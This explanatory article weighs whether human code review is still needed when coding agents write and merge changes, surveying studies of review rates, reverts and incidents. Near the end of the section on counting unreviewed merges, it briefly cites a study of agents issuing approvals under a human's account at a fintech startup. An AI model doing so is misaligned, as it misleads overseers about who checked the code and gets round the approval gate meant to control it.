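# Whether human code review is still necessary when coding agents merge their own changes

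## What code review is for and how a change can be merged without it

Code review is the practice of having someone other than the author read a software change, usually before it is merged into the team's shared code. For most of its history, both the author and the reviewer were people. A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits a codebase, runs commands and tests, and continues until a task is done. At some companies, agents now write most of the code, and they also review, approve and merge it. Whether a person still needs to read the code depends on the purpose of the review, and software teams have had several.

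### The path of one change

Suppose an online shop lets customers download their orders as a spreadsheet, and the download crashes whenever an order has no delivery date. A developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent works on its own copy of the code, so its changes don't affect anyone else yet. It finds the faulty function, adds three lines that handle an empty date, writes a test for that case, and runs the project's other tests.

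The agent then opens a pull request, which is a set of proposed code changes submitted for checks and approval before it joins the shared codebase. Meta calls this a diff. Reviewers see the old lines beside the new ones, with a description of what the change is for. The pull request may also come with artifacts, which are things other than the code that a person can review, such as a specification, a plan, a test or a test report.

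Opening a pull request starts continuous integration (CI), the automated builds, tests and other checks that run on every proposed change. CI is part of the merge gate, the set of checks and approvals required before anyone can merge a change. Merging a change, which Meta calls landing it, adds it to the shared codebase.

Each company decides what else the gate contains. Google's book chapter on code review describes three approvals. Another engineer confirms that the code is comprehensible and does what the author intended. A code owner, a named person who must approve any change to a given part of the code, agrees that the change belongs there. Someone with an internal qualification in the programming language confirms that the code follows the language's conventions. One colleague often gives all three approvals. Other gates assign each change to a risk tier, which reflects its estimated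 risk and sets how many people must approve it. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes such a gate on the team that builds Anthropic's coding agent. A classifier decides whether a pull request needs approval from zero, one or two people, and changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval.

Suppose one colleague approves the spreadsheet fix. On the Claude Code team, an approved change enters a merge queue, which reruns the checks on the latest version of the shared code because other changes may have arrived in the meantime. Merging and releasing are separate steps. The team puts new code behind a flag, a switch that turns it on or off, tries it on Anthropic's employees, and then releases it to customers in stages.

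If the fix breaks the download for overseas orders, the shop has a production incident, which is a failure in running software that affects users or the business and needs a response. The team can revert the fix by merging a change that undoes it, or repair the new fault with another change. Such repairs are corrective maintenance, as opposed to changes that add features or tidy the code.

This sequence does not technically require a human reader. If a team stops requiring a colleague's approval before a merge, the change still goes through CI, the queue and the staged release. A merge with no recorded review is called an unreviewed merge. The term is ambiguous when an AI reviewer has commented on the pull request, because some counts treat that as a review and others do not.

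### The purposes of review before agents

Formal review began as a way to find errors. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described a procedure that IBM had been using on its own systems. A moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester took part. After an overview and individual preparation, they went through the material together, covering about 150 lines of code an hour in sessions of two hours at most. They noted errors without stopping to look for solutions. Rework and a follow-up check came afterwards. In systems programming, the cycle took the four people some 90 to 100 hours of combined work. Fagan justified the expense on the grounds that fixing an error early cost 10 to 100 times less than fixing it in the last half of the process.

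Fagan measured inspections by their detection rate, the share of a product's existing errors that they found. In one systems programming project, design and code inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. At the insurer Aetna, inspections found 82% of the known errors in an eight-module program. Unit tests found the other 18%, and no more appeared in six months of use. Each figure comes from a single project and counts only errors that someone eventually noticed. Fagan cautioned that IBM's results did not represent every situation.

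Few companies kept up such a laborious process. By 2013, when Bacchelli and Bird studied Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, reviewers read changes in a software tool when it suited them and typed comments beside the lines. The two researchers observed and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by topic. Finding defects was still the leading motive for review, and 44% of the programmers put it first. Code improvement (readability, consistency, removing dead code) followed at 39%, then finding better solutions, passing on knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes, and sharing ownership of the code.

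In the comments themselves, however, improvements made up 29% and defects only 14%. Most of the defects were small logic errors, such as a missed corner case, and only five comments concerned security. Bacchelli and Bird attributed the shortfall in defects to reviewers' limited understanding of the changes. Programmers said that finding defects required more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review, and 91% said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review. Reviewers who knew the files well left deeper comments and caught subtler problems.

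In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, three Microsoft engineers, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), reported that only about 15% of review comments indicated a possible defect, let alone one serious enough to block the change. At least half concerned long-term maintainability, which is how easily and safely people can understand and change code later. They also found that review took about six hours a week per developer, and that the median wait for all the necessary approvals was about 24 hours.

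The title claims more than those numbers can support. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out that a share of comments is not a detection rate. A reviewer who caught every bug in a change but also left a dozen remarks about naming would score badly on the Microsoft measure and perfectly on Fagan's. In the 2013 study, Bacchelli and Bird also sampled only threads with at least two comments, so they would not have counted a bug that an author fixed without replying. It is safer to conclude that tool-based review produced mostly advice about maintainability and that reviewers rarely raised deep faults. Neither Microsoft study measured how many faults review kept out of the product.

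Google introduced code review mainly to make developers write code that other developers could understand, according to an interview in *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) with the early employee who introduced it. The company was then moving from quick prototypes to a codebase that future engineers would have to read. *Code Review at Google* (Söderberg, 2020) reports that Google later discovered further benefits, including better tests, consistent style and security oversight.

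The resulting review process at Google was light. Across 9 million reviewed changes, Sadowski and colleagues found a median of 24 modified lines, one reviewer, and less than four hours from start to finish. Developers spent about three hours a week reviewing. All 44 developers who answered a survey agreed that review at Google was valuable, although only two said the comments on their latest change had found a bug.

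This evidence predates coding agents, and two features limit how well it applies to them. First, people wrote the changes and could explain them. Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers went to talk to the author in person 20% to 40% of the time. Second, neither the Microsoft studies nor the Google one compared reviewed changes with similar unreviewed ones, and Sadowski and colleagues excluded changes without a reviewer from their data. Such a comparison is hard to make fairly because the two groups may differ for reasons other than review. If a team skips review only for changes that look safe, those changes may cause less trouble than the rest even if review prevents faults.

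### Degrees of autonomy

Companies now differ widely in how much of the decision to merge a change they leave to software. Traditionally, a person reads every change before it is merged. Google's chapter describes this arrangement, in which essentially every change, however small, needs a colleague's consent before the author can commit it.

In a more recent arrangement, software reviews the change and a person approves it. Anthropic sells a tool that works this way. Several agents search a pull request for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and post the rest as comments in order of severity. Anthropic's announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, describes approval as "still a human call", and according to the product's documentation, findings neither approve nor block a pull request. A team can enforce human approval with branch protection, a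 repository setting that requires a code owner's approval in the setup Anthropic teaches in its course material. The announcement also reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. This is a vendor's figure about its own product, and like the Microsoft percentages, it measures comments rather than faults prevented.

Software can also approve changes, at least when the risk looks low. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a language model that decides whether a diff is safe enough to land without human review.

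Some teams still have people review changes, but only after the merge. This practice predates coding agents. Sadowski and colleagues mention open-source projects in which trusted contributors add their changes first and receive reviews later, and Meta's deferred review follows the same order. The reviewer can still learn from the change, ask for corrections or have it reverted, but can no longer keep it out of the shared codebase.

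The software company StrongDM has agents build its software, and its instructions to them include the line "Code must not be reviewed by humans". *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes this line as one extreme of the current debate. At the other extreme, it cites the guidelines of the security organisation OWASP and the Linux distribution Debian, which require human review of every pull request on grounds of security and human responsibility.

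A company can use several of these arrangements at once. The Claude Code team sorts pull requests into risk tiers, so some merge with no human approval and others need approval from two people. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that a company "has human review" or "has dropped it" unless they also know the share of changes in each tier.

### Four senses of "necessary"

People who disagree about whether human review is necessary often have different purposes in mind. One purpose is a low defect rate, and review is necessary for that if more faults would reach users without it. The relevant evidence is reverts, production incidents and corrective maintenance.

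Maintainability is separate from correctness, because code can work and still be hard to change. The agent that fixed the spreadsheet download might have copied the shop's date-handling code into the export function instead of calling it. Every test would pass, but the next developer to change the date format would have to find both copies, or one of them would be wrong. Google's chapter treats this kind of problem as more important than correctness, which it describes as "not the primary benefit" the company gets from review.

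Review can also be necessary for shared understanding, which means that enough people know how a system works, and why, for the team to run and repair it. InfoQ (2026), reporting on a talk about human review, calls the erosion of a team's understanding cognitive debt. Sadowski and colleagues roughly measured how review counters it at Google, where developers had seen clearly more files through editing and reviewing together than through editing alone. Seeing a file doesn't guarantee understanding it, though, and the researchers left open how much reviewing adds to fluency.

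The remaining purpose of review is to make an identifiable person accountable for each change. Some managers in the 2013 Microsoft study wanted review partly so that nobody could secretly slip in a change. In regulated industries, the law may require such accountability.

Review can be necessary for one of these purposes and unnecessary for another. Suppose the three-line date fix is in software for which a named person is legally responsible. Automated tests and AI reviewers might catch every fault that a human reader would, so human review would not reduce the number of defects. Someone must still approve the change, because a test suite cannot bear legal responsibility. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents can replace human inspection of most changes, but retains human approval for high-risk changes, new architectural choices and regulated code with a legally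 accountable person. The purposes also differ in timing. A reviewer has to read a change before the merge to keep a fault out of the codebase, but a team could in principle build its shared understanding by reading the code a week later.

### More changes, no faster readers

The question has become pressing because agents produce many more changes, while people read about as fast as before. Microsoft's developers spent six hours a week on review, which would cover 900 lines at Fagan's pace of 150 lines an hour. Ordinary review is quicker and less thorough than a formal inspection, but Czerwonka and colleagues found that the share of useful comments fell noticeably once a change touched 20 or more files.

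There are now far more changes than such habits can handle. From 2014 to 2016, more than 25,000 Google developers produced about 20,000 reviewed changes on an average workday. Wang reports that the number of changes landing each day in Anthropic's main shared codebase rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September.

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590 in the summer of 2026. Of the 322 who answered questions about how their reviewing had changed, 71% said it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. Those who used AI to help with review did not report less difficulty keeping up. These are self-reports from one company, and the correlation cannot rule out that the most overloaded reviewers were the ones who turned to AI.

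Activity logs from a smaller company support the same conclusion. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a firm whose chief technology officer had asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. Output approached that target after ten months, and the load on each reviewer doubled. Automated review came to cover more pull requests than human review. Reverts and later fixes stayed flat, but a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. For these approvals, the merge record does not show how carefully the reviewer read the change, or whether they read it at all.

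## How many agent changes are merged with no person reviewing them

Merge records do not show whether a person read a change, so researchers counting unreviewed merges have to decide what to accept as evidence that someone read it.

Suppose the developer in the spreadsheet example runs the coding agent from a personal account. The agent opens the pull request under that account, and an AI reviewer posts two comments. The developer reads the three new lines and merges them without commenting. This change would be counted as reviewed if reviews by software are accepted, but as unreviewed if only human comments count, even though a person read all of it. If the developer had typed "looks good" before merging, that would be an independent review only if the agent is considered the author. If the agent is considered a tool, the developer is the author and has approved their own work.

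Researchers also differ in whether they count pull requests that were never merged. Counting those that were closed without anyone reading them raises the unreviewed share.

### Recorded reviews in popular repositories

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted review comments on GitHub, which hosts the code of many open-source projects. They used AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by coding agents, and kept repositories with at least 100 stars (roughly, user bookmarks). To compare fairly, they included only repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, which left 9,616 agent pull requests and 5,574 human ones.

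Of the agent pull requests, 71.08% had at least one review, but only software reviewed 57.63% of those. A person therefore took part in reviewing about 30% of all the agent pull requests. In total, 2,781 had no recorded review, 3,939 had reviews only from software, and 2,896 had at least one comment from a person.

The figure for human-authored pull requests in the same repositories was almost identical, at 30.8%, so a low rate of recorded human review was normal for these projects, whoever wrote the code. However, people reviewed without any AI reviewer in 25% of the reviewed human-authored pull requests, compared with only 8% of the reviewed agent-authored ones.

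The paper also states that most agent pull requests receive no review. This claim is based on a wider set of 33,596 agent pull requests, which includes those from repositories without human-authored pull requests in the dataset. In that set, 61% had no recorded review and 15.9% had human participation.

None of these figures measures the rate of unreviewed merges, because Duma and colleagues included unmerged pull requests. They also classed approvals without comments as "not reviewed", since they couldn't distinguish these from missing reviews in the records. The 30% therefore underestimates how often people looked. But it overestimates how often they assessed the code, because a comment telling an agent to fix something also counts as human participation.

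### Merged changes over time

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) counted only merged changes. Most of their paper analyses what developers write about code review, but they began with the histories of 2,860 public repositories, each with at least ten stars and pull requests from both agents and people. They treated a merged pull request as unreviewed if it had no human review, and they counted even its author's own participation as review.

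By this measure, teams merged more than half of agent pull requests without review in mid-2025. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the rate for human pull requests, which held steady at about 14%. The median project's rate was near zero in every month, so a minority of projects accounted for most of the unreviewed merges. Among repositories with agent pull requests, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

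Among projects that merged some pull requests unreviewed, the rate for agents' changes was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For human changes, it ranged only from 8% for new features to 14% for CI configuration. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects decide which agent changes to read by how risky they look. These rates leave out projects that review everything, so they overstate how often public repositories in general merge agents' tests unread. It still matters that agents' tests were reviewed less often than their refactoring or bug fixes, because a team that reads less of its code depends more on its tests.

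The fall to 12% pools all pull requests, which gives busy projects the most weight. When Agarwal and colleagues gave every project equal weight and averaged over the whole period, 34.5% of agent pull requests and 30.5% of human ones had no human review. They then separated the reviews by who took part:

| People in the review thread | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
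| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One person other than the author | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Here, "the author" of an agent's pull request means the developer who invoked the agent. By that definition, 25.4% of agent changes received independent review, compared with 48% of human changes. If the agent is counted as the author instead, the developer's review counts as independent, and the figure for agent changes rises to 65.5%.

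Whether a change counts as reviewed when only the developer who ran the agent has checked it depends on the purpose of the review. That developer did not write the code and can find faults in it much as a colleague would. But shared understanding needs a second person, and many projects have nobody to spare. Even in small repositories with more than 30 agent pull requests, a single reviewer handled most of them, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026).

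A rise in coverage is also weak evidence of how closely people read. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, across 11,429 reviews. As these reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their inline comments fell by 22%. Approval rates for human pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same period. These findings are compatible with the trend Agarwal and colleagues report, although they present the two as opposites. More agent changes can get a reviewer while each reviewer comments less on them.

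### Two samples from the summer of 2026

Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026), part of an index that tracks coding agents on public GitHub, gives more recent figures. Of 230 agent pull requests merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026, 44.3% had no human reviewer. For 16 July to 14 August, Amplifying reported that 54.5% of 268 had none. Both samples cover repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars. Amplifying's *Methodology* counts a reviewer as human only if the reviewer is neither a bot nor the pull request's author. Amplifying also publishes a weekly series of merges with no review records, which excludes any merge that a bot reviewed.

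The ten-point rise in unreviewed merging between the two samples, within two months, may partly reflect which agents were sampled. Chance alone would be an unlikely explanation if these were simple random samples from the same population, since a rough 95% confidence interval for the rise would run from 1 to 19 points. But Amplifying draws up to 120 pull requests for each agent, however many that agent produces, and the mix of agents changed. The second sample added ZCode, whose merged changes had a human reviewer only 13.3% of the time. Among the five agents with comparable figures in both periods, human review became less common for Cursor, Devin and OpenAI's Codex, barely changed for GitHub Copilot, and rose from 33.3% to 44.4% for Claude Code.

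Claude Code matters most here because it produces most of the agent changes. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) found some agent's mark on 21% of sampled public pull requests by the end of October, and Claude's on 19.8% of those opened on the last day of the month. An average weighted by use would mostly reflect Claude Code, and might well have moved towards more human review over the summer. Either way, two readings taken two months apart could not distinguish a trend from ordinary variation.

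The differences between agents also depend partly on which account opens the pull request. Copilot uses its own bot account, so the developer who requested the work can count as a reviewer. Claude Code often uses the developer's account, so that developer counts as the author and their reading of the code isn't counted as a review. This may help explain why Copilot's changes had a human reviewer 79.5% of the time in the second sample. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Devin also has its own account and its changes had a human reviewer 32% of the time.

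Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) interprets a high merge rate with a low review rate as a sign that the agent merges its own work. The records do not establish that, because a developer may have read the change and merged it from the account that opened it.

### Unapproved changes in five repositories

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' changes were merged without approval less often than people's in five busy repositories, which suggests that teams there didn't simply accept agents' code unchecked. The study compared 1,059 pull requests from agents (almost all from Devin) with 953 from people, all opened between January and June 2025. The human group excluded other bots and AI-written changes.

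Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agent pull requests and 53% of the human ones. Maintainers merged 95% of the approved agent pull requests and 96% of the approved human ones, but they merged 12% of the unapproved agent pull requests compared with 61% of the unapproved human ones. Combining these rates gives a figure closer to those in the other datasets. About 19% of merged agent pull requests and 36% of merged human ones had no approval from another account.

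The main reason is that people can often merge their own pull requests, whereas Devin's came from a bot account and needed a maintainer to merge them. When an unapproved human change was merged, its author did the merging 88% of the time. In the repository of the data company Airbyte, for example, authors merged 136 of their 145 unapproved pull requests, while only 8 of 97 unapproved agent pull requests were merged. Changes that an agent submits under a developer's account can be merged from that account if the developer has permission to merge. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), which covers a wider range of agents, the same account submitted and merged 77.51% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.63% of merged human ones.

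So the five repositories are evidence against the claim that agents' code is generally held to a lower standard. They are weaker evidence about the arrangement that has since become common, in which a developer runs the agent and merges the result.

Software can also be mistaken for a human reviewer. In the repository of crewAI, a toolkit for building AI agents, 220 of the 283 agent pull requests had a comment from a maintainer's account that began "This review was made by a crew of AI Agents". On 162 of them, it was the only comment from anyone but the author. Qi and colleagues counted these comments as third-party reviews, so their finding that 89% of agent pull requests received a review or comment overstates how many got a person's attention.

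One crewAI case suggests that code quality did not always decide whether a change was merged. Devin proposed deleting two lines that it said duplicated results in a prompt. An AI-written review appeared two minutes later, nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it after eight days for inactivity. Four weeks later a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the deletion within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

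### What people write when they do review

Human comments on agents' pull requests are often instructions to AI tools or other automation. Duma and colleagues sorted 6,354 human comments on agent pull requests, all from repositories where both humans and agents opened pull requests. They found that 25.92% told an AI tool to do something, such as fix a formatting error or rerun the tests, compared with 1.63% of comments on human pull requests. Another 8.55% of the comments on agent pull requests were commands to other automation. The remaining 65.53% were classed as ordinary human review, which overstates the amount of review because it includes comments such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). The researchers sorted the comments using fixed word patterns, which matched their own labels for 96.5% of 800 comments checked by hand.

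A reviewer who gives the agent an instruction may still have read the code carefully. Someone who notices a missing test might once have explained the problem to a colleague, and can now tell the agent to write the test. You can't tell from the comment alone whether the reviewer read the code or only saw a failed check.

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read the records of 364 merged agent pull requests and found no feedback loop and no commits by a reviewer in 79.1% of them. At least one of these appeared in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests, but in only 1 of Codex's 167. In some of the pull requests with neither, the change may have been fine, or the developer may have already corrected it before opening the pull request.

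*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an analysis by Haider and Zimmermann of 19,450 inline comments on 3,177 agent pull requests. Reviewers commented most often on functional correctness, and also on documentation, refactoring, style, testing and security. In the 2013 Microsoft study, by contrast, comments about improvements outnumbered those about defects. The two studies sorted comments differently, and Haider and Zimmermann had no human pull requests for comparison, so the contrast does not establish that review has shifted back to finding defects.

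Reviewers also contribute knowledge that is not in the change itself. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) checked 92,042 comments on agent pull requests, all written by people other than the pull request's author, for the names of existing functions, files or other items that the change had not touched. About 6.5% of the comments named such an item, and the true share is probably higher because the method misses many references. In one comment, a reviewer told the contributor that the documentation should feature a different function, already defined elsewhere in the repository. Comments like this could catch the duplicated date-handling code in the spreadsheet example. Farrag found no robust difference between agent and human pull requests, which suggests that people's changes need this kind of help too.

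Some reviewers decide whether to engage with a pull request before they look for faults in it. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, who said they would put effort into an agent's pull request if it was limited in scope, included the reasons for the change, and had a person behind it who would answer questions and maintain the code. These are stated preferences, but they suggest that some pull requests may receive no human comment because the reviewer saw nobody to discuss them with.

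### Public and private repositories

The published rates answer different questions, and putting them side by side shows how much depends on the definition.

| Source | Pull requests counted | Test for "no human review" | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | All opened, popular repositories with both kinds of author | No comment from a person | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, pooled, February 2026 | Merged | No person, author included | about 12% | about 14% |
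| Same, average project, whole period | Merged | No person, author included | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Same, average project, whole period | Merged | Nobody but the author | 74.6% | 52.0% |
| Amplifying, May to June 2026 | Merged | Nobody but the author | 44.3% | not measured |
| Amplifying, July to August 2026 | Merged | Nobody but the author | 54.5% | not measured |
| Qi and colleagues, early 2025 | Merged, five repositories | No approval from another account | about 19% | about 36% |

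In public repositories, agents' changes are often merged with no second person on record, but it is much less clear that they are often merged without anyone having read them. Where researchers applied the same test to human changes, they often found similar or higher unreviewed rates. The clearest disadvantage for agents' changes is that fewer of them are reviewed by someone other than the developer who ran the agent. Differences between projects also matter, because *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) associates higher unreviewed rates with more later maintenance of agents' code.

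Companies' private repositories could have lower rates of merges that no person reviewed. Many public GitHub projects have only one person, so independent review is impossible, while a company usually has colleagues available and can require their approval before merging. Few public projects have written rules about AI. Rahman and colleagues cite a count of 118 among the 1,000 most-starred repositories, and 74% of those 118 required human involvement.

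Private rates could also be higher, because a company can decide that some changes need no human approval, as the Claude Code team has. The best available figures come from Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which draws on data from 22,000 developers whose employers use Faros' measurement software. Merges without any review, human or automated, rose by 31.3% between each team's quarter of lowest AI use and its quarter of highest use. This contrasts with the falling rate in public repositories, but Faros gives only the relative change, not the starting level. If the 31.3% refers to the number of unreviewed pull requests rather than their share, part of the increase comes from more merging overall, which rose by 16.2% per developer. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in the data, so the increase mostly concerns code that people submitted, often with AI help.

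Outsiders cannot determine how many agent changes are merged without human review by counting the marks agents leave, because they cannot see private work and some ways of merging erase the marks. Companies can examine their own logs, but an approval from a person's account does not prove that the person gave it. *Who Approved This?* (2026) traced approvals that agents had issued under a human account at one fintech startup.

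## Defects and production incidents after agents' code is merged

Removing human review of agents' code lets more faults reach users only if the human reviewers were catching faults that tests and automated reviewers missed. Nobody can count those faults directly, so the evidence comes from later fixes, reverts and production incidents.

### What happened to each line

Xia and Miller followed individual lines of code in 182 public repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. They chose active projects where people and agents had each opened at least ten pull requests, and where agents had opened them in at least three months. The average project had about 1,860 commits (saved sets of changes) from people and about 170 from agents. They counted a commit as an agent's if its author name, email address or signature matched a known agent.

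Xia and Miller tracked each line that a commit added to see whether a later commit changed or deleted it, and they classified the later commit by its purpose. In the spreadsheet example, the agent added three lines for orders with no delivery date. If a colleague later rewrites one of them because overseas orders still crash the download, a bug fix has changed that line and the other two have survived. If the shop redesigns the whole export, all three may disappear even though nothing was wrong with them.

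Xia and Miller used hazard ratios to compare agents' lines of code with people's. The hazard ratio is the rate at which later commits change agents' surviving lines, divided by the rate for people's. A ratio of 1.5 means that an agent's line that has survived so far is 50% more likely than a person's to change on a given day. This method accounts for agents' lines being newer on average and so having had less time to change. Xia and Miller compared lines within the same repository and adjusted for the kind of file, such as source code, tests or documentation.

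Across all types of change, the hazard ratio was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), so there was no clear overall difference. Results varied widely by project, with agents' lines lasting longer than people's in some and less time in others.

Agents' code did need more corrective maintenance than people's, with a ratio of 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12). Bug fixes accounted for most of it. Within 180 days of the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's, a gap of about 13 lines per thousand. The ratios for reverts (1.42) and security fixes (1.20) were also above 1, but their intervals were too wide to rule out no difference.

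The true gap could be larger or smaller. Developers who paste in AI-written code without marking it count as human authors here, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. The classification also relies partly on commit messages, including standard prefixes such as "fix". If agents label their repairs more consistently than people do, the method will find a larger share of them. This could inflate the count of bug fixes to agents' lines, because agents made close to half of those fixes. However, the classifier agreed closely with one researcher's labels for 100 commits.

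People made the rest of those fixes, slightly more than half, so the fixes were not just agents correcting their own code. When agents' share of a repository's code was ten percentage points higher at the end of a month, the odds that a commit in the next month was a fix were about 8% higher. In a project where a fifth of commits are fixes, that would raise the share to about 21%. The odds rose by a similar amount when Xia and Miller counted only people's commits. However, they list no adjustment for calendar time, so projects that were gaining both agent code and users could show the same pattern even if agent code did not cause the extra fixes.

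Xia and Miller also ran security scanners on the changed files before and after each commit. Per line of source code, agents introduced 1.14 times as many warnings as people and 1.51 times as many high-severity ones. Agents also added outside software packages with known vulnerabilities 10% to 15% more often than people did. Some of the warnings may be false alarms. The real ones are a reason for stricter checks before merging, but not necessarily for human review, because a team can run the same scanners in CI and block the change automatically.

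### Unreviewed merges and later maintenance

To find out why agents' lines fared worse in some projects than in others, Xia and Miller calculated a hazard ratio for agents' lines relative to people's in each of 177 projects. They then related these ratios to six project characteristics. The share of pull requests merged without review had the strongest association, with a multiplier of 1.75 (confidence interval 1.01 to 3.04).

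The multiplier compares a project that reviews every merge with one that reviews none. If agents' lines change at the same rate as people's in the first project, the model predicts that they will change at 1.75 times the human rate in an otherwise similar project of the second kind. Few projects are at either extreme, so the paper also gives the result for a difference of ten percentage points in the share of unreviewed merges. Because the effect compounds, that difference corresponds to a multiplier of 1.75 to the power 0.1, which is 1.058, or an increase of about 6%. The same calculation for the ends of the interval gives a range from 0.1% to 12%.

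The 6% figure covers maintenance of every kind, including redesigns and new features, not just fixes for faults. The main analysis gave quite different ratios for all maintenance and for corrective maintenance, so the overall figure is a poor measure of faults.

The paper measures review by the share of a project's merged pull requests that "received no code review". That measure covers pull requests written by people as well as by agents, so the analysis never compares reviewed agent code with unreviewed agent code. The paper also does not separate human reviews from automated ones. If a bot's review counts, a project in which nobody reads the code could have an unreviewed rate of zero, and the result would then be about the value of having any review, human or automated. Xia and Miller acknowledge that their data cannot show whether automated review is worse than human review.

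The statistical support is thin. Together, the six characteristics explain 6% of the variation between projects. The interval for unreviewed merges barely excludes 1, and Xia and Miller chose the six characteristics after exploring the data, which makes a borderline result more likely to arise by chance.

The paper's remark about testing also conflicts with its own estimates. According to the text, limited test infrastructure was associated with a higher maintenance burden, though not significantly. But the multiplier for the share of changed files that are tests is 1.90 (0.85 to 4.26), so projects where tests made up more of the changed files tended to have a higher burden, though the interval is too wide to establish either direction. The estimates for agents' share of all changed lines and for the share of agents' own changes that were in source code were also opposite to the prediction.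 The paper's conclusion that weak safeguards go with more maintenance is therefore supported only by the estimates for unreviewed merging and technical debt (shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder), and the one for technical debt was not significant either.

The association could be a selection effect, in which groups differ because of who is in them, rather than a result of review. A developer experimenting with a young project may merge agents' changes unread and have agents rewrite them a week later because the project is unsettled. The finding is a reason to investigate unreviewed merging further, but it does not show how many faults a human reader would have prevented.

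### Twice the output, no rise in the share of reverts

At the company where 802 developers doubled their output, He and colleagues found no such deterioration. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The total number of pull requests reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, so the number without a human review rose roughly ninefold. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. If human reviewers had been stopping many serious faults, reverts would probably have become more common, but their share of pull requests declined slightly.

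Reverts can increase in total even if their share stays steady. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer opened 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Bug fixes rose by a factor of 2.6 and new features by 2.1. Without the company's records of reported bugs, they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

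He and colleagues checked whether a wave of repairs followed AI-written changes. In the one or two weeks after such a merge, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This check is coarse because the data did not show whether a fix touched the same files. Reverts are also a coarse measure, because a defect can be repaired without one. If the spreadsheet fix breaks overseas orders, the shop may have an agent repair the code within the hour instead of reverting it.

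The researchers interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems. The company had replaced much of its human review with automated review, so the case offers little evidence about merging changes without human or automated review.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Like He and colleagues, Xia and Miller found no clear difference in reverts. They did find a difference in bug fixes to particular lines, which He and colleagues could not trace. Agents' code could well need more small repairs without causing more failures serious enough for the code to be reverted.

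### What the industry figures count

Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work, reported in March 2026 that incidents per pull request were 242.7% higher in each team's periods of highest AI use than in its periods of lowest use. Monthly incidents were 57.9% higher, bugs per pull request 28.7% higher, and merged pull requests per developer 16.2% higher.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If incidents had risen by 57.9% and merged pull requests by 16.2% across the same group, incidents per pull request would have risen by about 36%. For that ratio to rise by 242.7%, merged pull requests would have had to fall by more than half.

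Averaging may explain the gap, because Faros calculated percentage changes team by team. Suppose two teams each merge 100 pull requests in both periods. One team's incidents rise from 2 to 12, an increase of 500%, and the other's fall from 20 to 17, a decrease of 15%. The average change is an increase of 242.5%, but the teams' combined incidents rise from 22 to 29, an increase of 32%. The figures may also come from different sets of teams, since not every company records every measure.

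A 57.9% rise in monthly incidents is serious whatever the cause. Larger changes may explain part of it, since the average pull request grew by 51.3%. Faros leaves open whether size accounts for most of the decline in quality. Like Faros' count of unreviewed merges, the figures mainly describe people working with AI tools. They also compare different periods, and other things may have changed at these companies over the two years.

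Merges without any review rose alongside the incidents, but Faros does not report how incidents from reviewed and unreviewed changes compare. It attributes the rise in incidents to code that was not ready when it arrived for review. It advises companies to improve what AI tools produce before adding reviewers, and to require that a person or an agent review every change.

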